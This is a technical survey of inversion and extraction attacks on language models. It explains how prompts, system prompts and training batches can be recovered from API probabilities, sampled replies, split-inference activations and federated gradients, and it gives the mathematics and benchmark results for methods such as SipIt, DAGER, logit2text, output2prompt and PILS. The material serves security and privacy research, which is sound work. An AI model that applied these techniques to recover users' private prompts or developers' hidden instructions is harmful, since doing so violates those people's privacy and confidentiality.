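# Recovering Training Data and Prompts from Language Models: Outputs, Gradients and Activations Compared

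## What an attacker can see, and what counts as recovery

A large language model continues text by turning it into numbers, computing with them and picking the next word or piece of a word. Some of these numbers leave the machine that runs the model, because a company sells access to the model over the internet or because several parties run or train it together. A recipient can often reconstruct the text from these numbers, which is called inversion. An attacker who has none of these numbers can still use extraction, which means prompting a trained model until it outputs passages it memorised during training. The texts at risk include medical questions, unpublished program code, the instructions that companies write for their chatbots, and copyrighted articles and books.

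Published success rates range from near zero to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from what the attacker receives, what they already have, and how closely the recovered text must match the original to count as a success.

### From a sentence to the next token

A tokenizer first cuts a question such as "Why is the sky blue?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model then looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one row of 4,096 numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. Anyone with the table can reverse the process up to this point by matching rows to tokens.

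The rows, or embeddings, next pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3-8B. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. The output is again one vector per token, called the activation, or in some papers the hidden state or internal state. The number of entries in this vector is the model's hidden width, *d*.

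In models that generate text, attention is causal, so the activation at a given position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it. In encoder models such as BERT, which are used to classify or index text, every activation depends on the whole text. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) can therefore recover a generating model's input one position at a time from the left, but for encoders it has to solve for all positions together.

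After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by an output matrix to get the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, and the model appends it to the text and repeats the process. If the question about the sky is six tokens long, Llama-3-8B computes 6 × 4,096 = 24,576 numbers at each layer, then about 128,000 logits for the next position, and then a single token.

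### One training step

During training, the model computes probabilities for the next token at each position in a text. The loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. The gradient measures, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The trainer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and this change is called the update.

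One gradient usually covers a batch of several texts. For a weight matrix inside an attention layer it has a simple form, which Kalikman and colleagues use as their starting point:

G = Zᵀ D

Each row of Z is the activation of one token in the batch, and the matching row of D shows how the loss depends on the layer's output for that token. The product is a sum with one term per token, so the gradient G combines all the tokens in the batch and has the same size whether the batch holds one sentence or a hundred.

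### Where the signals leave the machine

A customer of a commercial model sends text to an API, a programming interface, and gets a reply. Some replies contain more information than others. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) tested prompt recovery with four kinds of access: the full set of next-token probabilities, only the highest few, the probability of a particular token on request, and sampled text. Most chatbot users see only the sampled text.

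Federated learning lets hospitals, law firms or banks train a model jointly without pooling their records, but it exposes gradients. In each round, as *SPEAR++* (2025) describes the protocol, a central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client computes an update on its own data and returns it as a gradient or a change in weights, without sending the raw text. The server then combines the updates into a new model for the next round.

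In split inference, the client runs a model's first few layers on its own device and sends the resulting activations over a network to a server, which runs the rest. This lets a phone use a model far too large for its memory, and the vendor doesn't have to share most of the weights. In the main setup of *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026), the client runs the first five layers. The server receives one activation per token and returns the result. Split training divides the model in the same way. The client sends activations to the server, and the server sends back gradients that the client uses to update its own layers.

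Activations also reach other parties. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) points to outside auditors who inspect activations for signs of factual error or manipulation, and to groups of servers that split a model too large for one machine.

### Three targets

An attacker may want to recover the prompt a model is processing, the batch it is training on, or text it memorised in earlier training. The prompt may be a user's question or the system prompt, meaning the instructions a developer places before the user's text and usually keeps hidden.

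Inversion suits the current prompt and the current batch because the model computes a signal from exactly that text. The attacker can use the signal in a search or train a model to decode it. In a search, the attacker adjusts a trial input until it produces the observed signal. Fan and Wang start from random embeddings, run them through the client's layers, and adjust them over 2,000 steps to reduce the distance to the intercepted activations. They then replace each embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary. In the training approach, the attacker collects many pairs of texts and signals and trains a second model to translate signals back into text. This takes more work at the outset and little per victim, but it works less well when the victim's text is unlike the attacker's examples.

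Memorised text offers no such signal. By the time of the attack, training is over and the gradients are usually gone. Only the weights remain, and all the training text has shaped them together. The attacker therefore samples the model's output and looks for passages from the training data. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), concludes that extraction "differs in kind" from inverting an observed signal and treats it as a neighbouring problem. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise lists leaking training data and stealing prompts as separate goals in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

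Success in recovering one target is weak evidence that an attacker can recover the others. A model that had memorised nothing would still compute activations from the current prompt, and an attacker could still invert them. If a model reproduces a novel from its training data, that is not evidence that an attacker can read another user's prompt. Gradient attacks recover training text, but only from the batch used to compute the observed gradient.

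Defences are also specific to what the attacker can see. Zhou and colleagues note that adding noise to a model's outputs does not protect the activations in a split system. Secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined update of many clients to a federated server, does not protect embeddings that a company releases.

System prompts are a somewhat less clear case, because the text is in the model's input and the model can repeat it. According to NIST, a small set of fixed queries obtained more than 60% of prompts for some pairs of model and dataset. Such an attack has the same target as an inversion attack but doesn't involve inversion.

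An attack's signal and target are a safer guide to what it did than the term used in the paper's title. "Model inversion" began as a name for attacks on classifiers such as face recognisers, which produce a typical face for a class rather than a particular photograph. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of image models, found no agreed definition of "data reconstruction" and no agreed way to score it.

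### The attacker's position

An attacker has white-box access if they have the model's weights, and black-box access otherwise. NIST defines a white-box attacker more strictly, as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data. That definition makes little sense for attacks meant to recover the data, and papers on inversion generally use "white-box" to mean access to the architecture and weights alone. NIST calls the many cases in between gray-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights.

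Having the weights and seeing a rich signal are separate advantages. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who sees only output text but has the weights, because the model is open and several machines run it jointly. The auditor in Dong and colleagues has activations but no weights. Such an auditor can train a translator on activations from their own texts. They can also check whether the hidden model descends from a public one, as many do, and run a white-box attack on that public model.

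The attacker's conduct also matters. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol and tries to learn from what it legitimately receives. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) specifies that an honest-but-curious federated server may not modify the model, the loss function or the training procedure, or interfere with what runs on the client's machine.

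A malicious server alters these things to increase the leak. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack on split training in which the server returns forged gradients that gradually push the client's layers towards producing activations the server can decode. Such tampering can recover much more, but clients may detect it by inspecting the model or the gradients. A high recovery score from an attack that relies on tampering is therefore poor evidence of what unmodified training leaks.

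### Scoring a reconstruction

The strictest score is the exact-match rate, the share of texts in which every token is correct. Token recovery is the share of tokens that are correct and in the right position, which *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) calls positional accuracy.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) defines token F1, which ignores order, as the harmonic mean of precision, the share of reconstructed tokens that occur in the original, and recall, the share of original tokens that occur in the reconstruction. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures matches between runs of one to four tokens and is lowered if the reconstruction is shorter than the original. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, while ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order,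 with gaps allowed.

An example shows how far the scores can part. Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, this text has 32:

"My father is 71 and takes warfarin for his heart. Last night he fell downstairs and hit his head. Should I take him to the hospital now or wait?"

Suppose one attack returns the text with "aspirin" in place of "warfarin". A second returns everything except the opening "My". A third produces a paraphrase: "Dad, 71, who uses blood thinners, tumbled down some stairs yesterday evening and banged his skull. Does this need an emergency visit?"

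| Score | One wrong token | First token missing | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token recovery | 96.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Token F1 | 96.9% | 98.4% | 16.9% |
| BLEU | 91.6 | 96.8 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 96.9% | 98.4% | 16.9% |

If one token in a 32-token text is wrong, token recovery is 96.9%, but the text counts as a complete failure under exact match. BLEU drops below 96.9% because the wrong token also breaks two of the 31 pairs, three of the 30 triples and four of the 29 runs of four. If the copy instead omits the first token, every later token shifts by one place and token recovery falls to zero, although a reader would find the copy nearly perfect.

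The paraphrase shares only "71", "and", "his" and two punctuation marks with the original, but it still reveals the age, the type of medicine and the accident. Cosine similarity is meant to catch such cases. A separate model, called a sentence encoder, turns each text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Texts with the same meaning should score close to 1 whatever their wording. *PTP* (2026) lists both cosine similarity and BERT F1 as robust to paraphrasing. BERT F1 compares the two texts token by token, using vectors that reflect meaning in context. Because word-overlap scores can miss paraphrases, Zhou and colleagues recommend pairing them with measures of meaning.

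None of the token scores depends on which token is wrong. If the attack had recovered "warfarin" correctly but returned "today" for "now", every figure in the first column would be the same, even though the drug's name is more sensitive.

Cosine similarity also has a weakness, because a worthless reconstruction does not score zero. Dong and colleagues ran an older attack on activations from the second layer of Llama-2 and recovered no correct tokens (a token F1 of 0), but the cosine similarity was 44 out of 100. A reported similarity of 60 or 70 is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the score of a failed attempt.

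The same experiments, on 479 short prompts, show why one metric is not enough to judge recovery. At layer 2, one of the team's own attacks reached a token F1 of 88 and a similarity of 94, and recovered 53% of the prompts exactly. At layer 8, the token F1 was again 88 and the similarity rose to 96, but the exact-match rate fell to 6% because the recovered texts contained stray tokens but were otherwise right. *Language Model Inversion* reports a similar spread for prompts recovered from the probabilities of Llama-2 7B, with a token F1 of 78, a BLEU score of 59, and 27% of prompts exact.

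The gap between strict and lenient scores widens as texts get longer. If an attack gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, it will reproduce a 32-token text perfectly in about 72% of cases and a 500-token text in fewer than 1%. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only a guide. Dong and colleagues tested their attack on long medical and programming prompts. They recovered the longest, at 4,112 tokens, with a token F1 of 87, but their exact-match rate across the long prompts was zero.

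## What the mathematics says each signal reveals

No attack, however skilled, can distinguish two texts that produce exactly the same signal. If every text produces a different signal, the signal identifies the text in principle, although finding that text may still be hard. Activations, gradients and outputs differ in whether two texts can produce the same signal. Most of the proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers.

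### Different prompts give different activations

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same value. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that decoder-only transformers, the causal models that generate text, are almost surely injective on prompts, meaning with probability one over the random weights that a model starts with. This holds even though some steps inside a transformer give the same result for many different inputs. Normalisation discards the overall size of a vector, and attention replaces many vectors with a weighted average. The whole model can still be injective on prompts because they form a long but finite list of token sequences, which is far more limited than the set of all possible vectors.

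The theorem concerns the activation of the last token after the final layer, written r(s; θ) for a prompt s and weights θ. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer. Every component must be real-analytic, which means that around each point a power series describes it exactly. Softmax qualifies, and so does GELU, a common choice for the curved function inside the feed-forward network. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

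r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for all s ≠ s′

The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic because its parts are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on a sheet of paper has no area. One setting of the weights at which the two activations differ is therefore enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, switching off everything except the embeddings gives such a setting. If they first differ earlier, an attention head can be set to copy information from that point to the last position. Random weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one. Because the list of prompts is finite, the sets of weights at which any two prompts share an activation still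 have no volume when combined, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not steer the weights into the exceptional set. Almost everywhere, a gradient step stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening it, so weights initially drawn from a distribution with a density still have one after any finite number of steps. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the last-token activation at every layer and to other smooth training methods, such as the Adam optimiser.

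Anyone can build an exception by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. Finite precision is a more serious gap between the theorem and real models. Von Strauss points out that computers store weights on a finite grid, where the volume argument no longer strictly applies, and that training steps such as clipping also fall outside the proof.

In a real model, some different prompts must produce the same last activation, because there are more possible prompts than activations. The last activation of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so at 16 bits per entry it can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 2^67,900 possible sequences of 4,000 tokens. Nearly all of these sequences are gibberish, so the count doesn't show whether any prompts that people write collide.

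Evidence from ordinary text supports the theorem, which is a concern for privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and program code, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs, again finding no collisions.

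### Distinct activations can be very close

Two activations that differ only in the tenth decimal place are distinct, but rounding or a little noise will hide the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between the activations of any two prompts they tested was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

Certain prompts produce final activations that are much closer together. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the difference between the two final activations shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance. This happens because attention computes an average, and one more copy of a token hardly changes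 the average of a thousand. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the difference fell close to the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. With varied digits, the difference took longer to shrink, and a comma after every third digit kept the activations well apart.

Later work, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), treats this shrinking distance as one form of "over-mixing", which increases with the number of layers and the context length. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, because in exact arithmetic the distance approaches zero without reaching it. It is also consistent with the measurements of Nikolaou and colleagues, who found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance first rises with prompt length and then levels off. Their prompts were samples of ordinary text, and two such samples rarely differ by only a single repeated token.

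Von Strauss defined the margin *m* of a set of prompts as the smallest distance between the activations of any two of them. If an error moves every activation by less than *m*/2, no two can become identical. An error of *m*/2 could move the closest pair to their midpoint, so *m*/2 is the exact limit.

This gives a rule for rounding. If one rounds every entry to a grid with step δ, each entry moves by at most δ/2 and the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. Rounding therefore cannot cause a collision if

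δ < m / √d

At a width of 4,096 the square root is 64, so with a margin of 0.62 the guarantee holds for any step below about 0.0097. The number of bits sets the step. Let R be the largest absolute value of any activation entry at a layer. Spreading 8 bits evenly over the range from −R to R gives a step of 2R/255, while 4 bits give 2R/15. The guarantee therefore holds at 8 bits if R is below about twice the margin, but at 4 bits only if R is below about an eighth of it.

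Von Strauss tested this on Llama-3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, and found no collisions at full precision or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers, where the condition fails. The rounding was crude because it used a single scale for each layer, so a few very large entries could leave most of the 16 levels unused. A better scheme would probably cause fewer collisions.

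Nikolaou and colleagues also rounded to 4 bits and found no collisions, but they rounded the weights, which produces a slightly different model whose activations still have fine resolution. Von Strauss studied the situation an eavesdropper faces when a split system compresses its activations before sending them.

The effect of context length on ordinary prompts is less clear. Von Strauss divided the distance between two activations by the number of positions at which the prompts differ, and looked at the most tightly packed 1% of pairs. This ratio tended to fall as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, especially in the larger models, while the margin stayed fairly stable relative to the size of the activations. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself, because two unrelated prompts of 512 tokens differ almost everywhere and the same distance is therefore divided by a much larger number.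 The repeated-token theorem is better evidence that long contexts can hide a small change.

So far the attacker has had only the last token's activation. In split inference the server receives an activation for every token, which makes recovering the prompt far easier. Once the attacker knows the first nine tokens, the tenth activation depends only on the tenth token, so they have to tell apart 128,000 candidate tokens instead of every possible prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this step succeeds if the error in the activation is less than half the smallest gap between the candidates' activations. Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt by repeating the step for each token from left to right.

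### Gradients confine the inputs to a subspace

Deriving the formula G = Zᵀ D from the previous section shows what survives when a gradient mixes the tokens of a batch. A linear layer computes Y = ZW, where W is the weight matrix and Z has d columns and one row for each of the b tokens. The k-th output for token i is

Yᵢₖ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ Wⱼₖ

If the weight Wⱼₖ rises slightly, this output changes by Zᵢⱼ times as much. Let Dᵢₖ be the error signal, meaning the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The weight affects the loss through every token, so the chain rule gives a sum over tokens:

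Gⱼₖ = Σᵢ Zᵢⱼ Dᵢₖ, or in matrix form G = Zᵀ D

The gradient G is the transposed input times the error signal D, so each column of G is a weighted sum of the b input activations, with weights given by the corresponding column of D. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. Since every column of G is a combination of the same b vectors, G has rank at most b.

The converse, that every input is a combination of the columns of G, matters more to an attacker. It holds when b is smaller than d and the rows of D are linearly independent, meaning that no token's error signal is a combination of the others'. There is then a matrix R for which DR is the identity matrix, so GR = Zᵀ. The attacker does not know R, but its existence proves that the columns of G and the inputs span the same subspace.

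*DAGER* (2024), an attack that recovers training batches, uses this fact as a membership test. The attacker looks up a candidate token's activation and measures its distance from the span of the gradient's columns. If the distance is close to zero, the token may have been in the batch. The independence condition usually holds in practice, but a token that has no influence on the loss contributes nothing to G, so the test cannot find it.

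An example with d = 3 and b = 2 shows both the strength and the weakness of the test. Let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let their error signals be (2, 1) and (1, −1). The two columns of the gradient are then

2·(1, 0, 1) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3)

1·(1, 0, 1) − 1·(0, 1, 1) = (1, −1, 0)

The attacker sees only (2, 1, 3) and (1, −1, 0), neither of which was an input. Both lie in the plane where the third entry equals the sum of the first two, and so do the two inputs. The candidate (1, 1, 0) fails the test, since 1 + 1 is not 0. The candidate (1, 1, 2) was never an input either, but it passes because it is the sum of the two inputs.

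A false match of this kind occurs only if a vocabulary entry happens to lie in the subspace. A plane has no volume in three-dimensional space, so a random vector almost surely lies outside it. In higher dimensions, a random vector is usually far from the subspace. On average, a fraction (d − b)/d of its squared length lies outside a b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. For GPT-2, which has a width of d = 768, and a batch of b = 391 tokens, this fraction is 49%, so a typical vector's distance from the subspace is about 70% of its length.

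Some false matches occur because trained embeddings are not random vectors and a practical test must allow for rounding errors. *DAGER* tested the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary to find those that could begin one of 32 texts, which contained 391 tokens in total. Fewer than 300 passed. A second test, on the gradient of the next attention layer, left exactly the 32 correct tokens.

In some models, including Llama, the embeddings carry no position information, so a token enters the first layer as the same vector wherever it appears. Even a perfect test at that layer can therefore show only that "warfarin" was in the batch, not where, how often or in which text. The second layer helps because its inputs also reflect the preceding words.

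The test weakens as the batch fills the available dimensions. In a model of width 4,096, 4,095 linearly independent inputs leave one direction uncovered, but a random vector typically lies only 1/64 of its length away from the subspace they span, and small errors can exceed that distance. With 4,096 linearly independent inputs, for example from eight texts of 512 tokens, the columns span the whole space and every token in the vocabulary passes the test.

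Noise can cause the same problem in a small batch, because random noise in every entry almost surely gives the gradient full rank. The attacker then has to guess which directions carry the signal. Kalikman and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with an optimization that gradually reduces a candidate's distance from the subspace.

The gradient still contains information when the span test fails. The gradient of a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has almost 17 million entries, and the attacker can check any complete guess by computing its gradient. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) narrow the search by examining each attention head's part of the gradient. They assemble candidate sentences from the tokens that fit best, compute a gradient for each sentence, and look for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the observed total.

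In tests on GPT-J-6B, which has a width of 4,096, the method recovered much of the text in batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, with a ROUGE-L of 76. It still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews, well past the point of full rank. The method favours fluent sentences, so some correct words may come from the language model's predictions, and it is not guaranteed to succeed. Even so, the results show that b = d is the limit of one test, and that exceeding it does not make the text private.

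### About d numbers fix the output distribution

A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens returns 128,000 probabilities for the next token, but far fewer numbers determine them. The logits are ℓ = Wh, where h is the final activation, which has d entries, and W is the output matrix, which has one row per token. Every logit vector is therefore a linear combination of the d columns of W. In Llama-3-8B, d is 4,096, so the logits lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 128,000-dimensional space.

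Softmax hides the absolute size of the logits but keeps their differences. For any two tokens i and j,

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

Here wᵢ is the row of W for token i. Each difference between two log-probabilities gives one linear equation in the d unknown entries of h, so d + 1 probabilities give d equations. If the equations are independent and the attacker knows W, the attacker can solve for h and compute every other probability.

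In a toy model with d = 2, five tokens have the rows A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1), D = (0, 0) and E = (2, 0). An attacker who learns the probabilities of A, B and D can calculate those of C and E. If A has probability 2/16, B has 3/16 and D has 1/16, then A is twice as likely as D, so the first entry of h is log 2. B is three times as likely as D, so the second entry is log 3. C must then be 2 × 3 = 6 times as likely as D, and E must be 2 × 2 = 4 times as likely, which gives them probabilities of 6/16 and 4/16.

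*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* proved that an attacker who doesn't know W can still obtain h up to an unknown linear transformation. Its method, PILS, feeds this compressed form to a model that reconstructs the prompt. In practice, PILS uses d + 100 randomly chosen tokens because some rows of W are almost linearly dependent. If outside estimates of GPT-3.5 Turbo's width are right, PILS would need about 4,600 of the model's log-probabilities instead of all 100,277.

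If the full next-token distribution determines the final activation, and the final activation almost surely determines the prompt, as the injectivity theorem states, then in exact arithmetic a single distribution almost surely identifies the whole prompt. In principle, a provider that releases complete probabilities therefore reveals as much as one that releases the final activation.

A sampled token reveals much less. If the vocabulary has V entries, one token can distinguish at most V cases, so it carries at most log₂ V bits, or about 17 for Llama-3-8B. It reaches this maximum only if the attacker considers every token equally likely. Usually a few continuations are far more likely than the rest, so the token carries only a few bits.

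Repeated sampling can gradually reveal the probability distribution from which the model draws its tokens. This is slow for rare tokens, since a token with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million draws. If the model always returns its most likely token, repeating the same query adds no information.

### More information does not guarantee an easier attack

The table below gives the sizes of Llama-3-8B's signals for a 100-token prompt, assuming 16 bits per number. The last column is an upper limit on what each signal could reveal. The prompt contains at most 1,700 bits.

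| Signal | Numbers | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of all tokens at one layer | 409,600 | 6,553,600 |
| Final activation of the last token | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Full next-token distribution | about 128,000 | 65,536 |
| One sampled token | 1 | 17 |

The model computes each of these signals from the one above it, adding only a random draw at the last step. By the data-processing inequality, each step can lose information about the prompt but cannot add any. Full activations therefore hold at least as much information about the prompt as the next-token distribution, which holds at least as much as the sampled token.

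This ordering applies only to the activations of all tokens at a layer taken together, because the output also depends on earlier positions. It can fail if the sender rounds or perturbs the activations before the attacker sees them. It also covers only a single next token, and a long reply may reveal more than the full distribution for one token rounded to a few digits.

Gradients don't fit into this sequence because they depend on the training targets as well as the inputs, and they are computed over a batch of texts instead of a single prompt. The gradient is a sum over the texts in the batch, so swapping two texts leaves it unchanged, and no attack can recover their order from it.

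Attacks that use the same information can perform very differently, so the ordering also doesn't rank attacks by success. Nikolaou and colleagues gave three methods the same activations from one layer of GPT-2 for 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. SipIt recovered every prompt in an average of 28 seconds. Trying the vocabulary in random order also recovered every prompt, but took 3,890 seconds. An older method that uses gradients to search for prompts ran for more than 6,000 seconds and recovered none.

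The form of the signal can matter too. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* compared an earlier attack on the full distribution with a version of PILS that uses a compact form of it and is limited to one generation step. The two inputs are equivalent in theory, but on Llama 2 Chat the earlier attack recovered 17.0% of prompts exactly and PILS recovered 24.3%. On the base version of Llama 2, the rates were 26.6% and 27.0%, so the compact form seems to help the reconstruction model only in some cases.

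An attack may also recover some kinds of words more accurately than others. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reconstructed inputs to GPT-2 small by adjusting embeddings continuously and committing to one token at a time. Most of its errors were on frequent function words (words like "the" and "of"), whose embeddings lie close together, and it almost never got content words wrong. A reconstruction that doesn't match the text exactly may therefore still expose the sensitive part.

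An attacker who already knows a lot may need little additional information. Picking one prompt from 1,000 known candidates takes about 10 bits, which a single sampled token could in principle supply.

Two signals can both identify the prompt but require vastly different numbers of trials to find it. An attacker who has the activations of all 20 tokens can test one position at a time, which takes at most 20 × 128,000, or about 2.6 million, trials. A blind search using only the last activation would have to cover about 10^102 sequences. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the prompt is almost surely unique in this case too, but they left finding it efficiently to future work.

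## Laboratory tests of recovering prompts from model outputs

A full set of next-token probabilities almost surely identifies the prompt, but the proof of this gives no practical way to recover it. In most laboratory attacks, researchers therefore train a second model, the inverter, to reconstruct prompts from the target model's outputs. They train it on known prompts and the outputs they produce, then test it on prompts outside the training set. Most of these attacks do not need the target's weights. The attacker needs a stock of prompts and enough access to the target, or to a similar model, to produce training pairs.

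An inverter also learns what prompts usually look like and fills gaps in the evidence with likely wording. Its score therefore depends on how closely the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Several of the studies use Instructions-2M, a collection of 2.33 million instructions that *Language Model Inversion* assembled from public datasets. About 1.8 million come from one dataset, LaMini, whose prompts average 21 words. Prompts held out at random from this collection are short and much like the training data, so scores on them probably overstate how well an attack would recover a stranger's prompt.

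### One probability distribution

The first of these attacks, which later papers call logit2text, uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. *Language Model Inversion* first checked that these probabilities keep traces of much earlier words. The researchers replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages and compared the distributions later in the text. Differences in the probabilities of likely tokens could fade, but small differences remained across the thousands of unlikely tokens.

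The inverter is T5-base, a pretrained model with 222 million parameters, an encoder that processes an input sequence and a decoder that writes an output sequence. T5-base takes vectors of 768 numbers as input, so the researchers cut Llama-2's 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 blocks and trained a small network to turn each block into a vector that T5-base could process like a word.

The prompts had at most 64 tokens. On the chat version of Llama-2 7B, logit2text recovered 23.4% of held-out prompts exactly, slightly less than on the base version, which has had no training as an assistant. An inverter trained on one sampled text reply per prompt, instead of the model's output probabilities, recovered no prompts exactly, but its token F1 was 65, compared with 76 for logit2text.

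The attack often got names and numbers wrong. One prompt asked whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The reconstruction kept the structure of the question but asked whether J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* won the Pulitzer Prize, and it gave the correct publication year for Salinger's book. When the researchers inserted personal details into prompts, the attack recovered 76% to 87% of countries but under 6% of first names and under 2% of last names.

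The size of the target model made little difference. In a smaller version of the experiment, BLEU stayed between 38 and 40 across four sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Enlarging the inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8, so a larger inverter could probably exceed the main experiment's scores.

### Probabilities that the API does not show

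Commercial APIs rarely return all the probabilities. Some let customers set a logit bias, a number added to the logit of a chosen token, for example to discourage a word. Many also let customers set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0, the model always returns its most likely token. *Language Model Inversion* showed that these two settings are enough to recover all the probabilities.

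Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.5, and the attacker wants to find the probability of another token, which is 0.001. The second token replaces the first in the output only when its bias exceeds log(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2. The attacker can find this threshold by repeated halving. A bias of 8 is enough and 4 is too little, 6 is too little and 7 is enough, and so on. If bᵢ is the threshold for token i, then

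pᵢ = p_max · e^(−bᵢ)

The probabilities add up to 1, which gives p_max, the probability of the most likely token. Halving an interval of width 8 ten times locates a threshold to within 0.01, so a single prompt takes about 320,000 queries with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If the API also reports the probabilities of its two most likely tokens, one query per token is enough.

Without logit bias, an attacker may see only the highest few probabilities, and logit2text performed poorly with so few. In the smaller experiment, BLEU was 4.6 with the top 10 probabilities, 21.4 with the top 1,000, 30.7 with the top 10,000 and 38.5 with all of them. The score with the top 1,000 was well below the full score even though those tokens held 98% of the probability on average. In exact arithmetic, the top 10,000 probabilities determine all the others, so the gap between 30.7 and 38.5 reflects a limit of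 the inverter, not a lack of information.

### Many ordinary replies

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used a model's text replies instead of its probabilities. Their method, output2prompt, collects 64 replies to the same hidden prompt, on the theory that differences between the replies give information about the prompt. For example, when they gave Llama-2 Chat a multiple-choice question about non-renewable resources, every reply shown in the paper answered "coal", but only one mentioned that the question had offered options.

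The inverter is again T5-base. Attention compares every token with every other, so encoding *n* replies of *l* tokens together takes memory proportional to n²l². Zhang and colleagues reduced this to nl² by encoding each reply separately and passing all the results to the decoder. With 16 replies, this cut memory use from 29.6 to 7.4 gigabytes. Encoding the replies separately also lowered the share of prompts recovered exactly from 25.0% to 21.1%.

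Training output2prompt took four hours on one graphics processor and used 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M, about 1% of what logit2text needed. Its exact-match rate was close to logit2text's on Llama-2 Chat and well above it on the base model, at 41%. With 32 replies per prompt, output2prompt already had a higher BLEU score than logit2text. Going from 64 replies to 256 added less than one point.

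The replies have to vary, so Zhang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common than in normal use. At a temperature of 1.0, BLEU fell from 57 to 45.

### Probabilities over several steps

PILS, the method in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, combines the two approaches. It records the probabilities at each step of the reply and can store each step as about *d* numbers because the logits lie in a small subspace. Training a T5-base inverter on Instructions-2M took about a week on four GPUs. An inverter trained on the first 32 steps of each reply did even better when given 64 steps at test time.

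The table compares results on held-out Instructions-2M prompts, with Llama-2 7B Chat as the target.

| Source | Signal | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Inversion*, text baseline | One reply | 0% | 65.1 | 25.6 |
| *Language Model Inversion* | Probabilities at one step | 23.4% | 75.8 | 58.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 replies | 21.1% | 79.5 | 56.8 |
| *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* | Probabilities at 64 steps | 51.1% | 88.9 | 79.4 |

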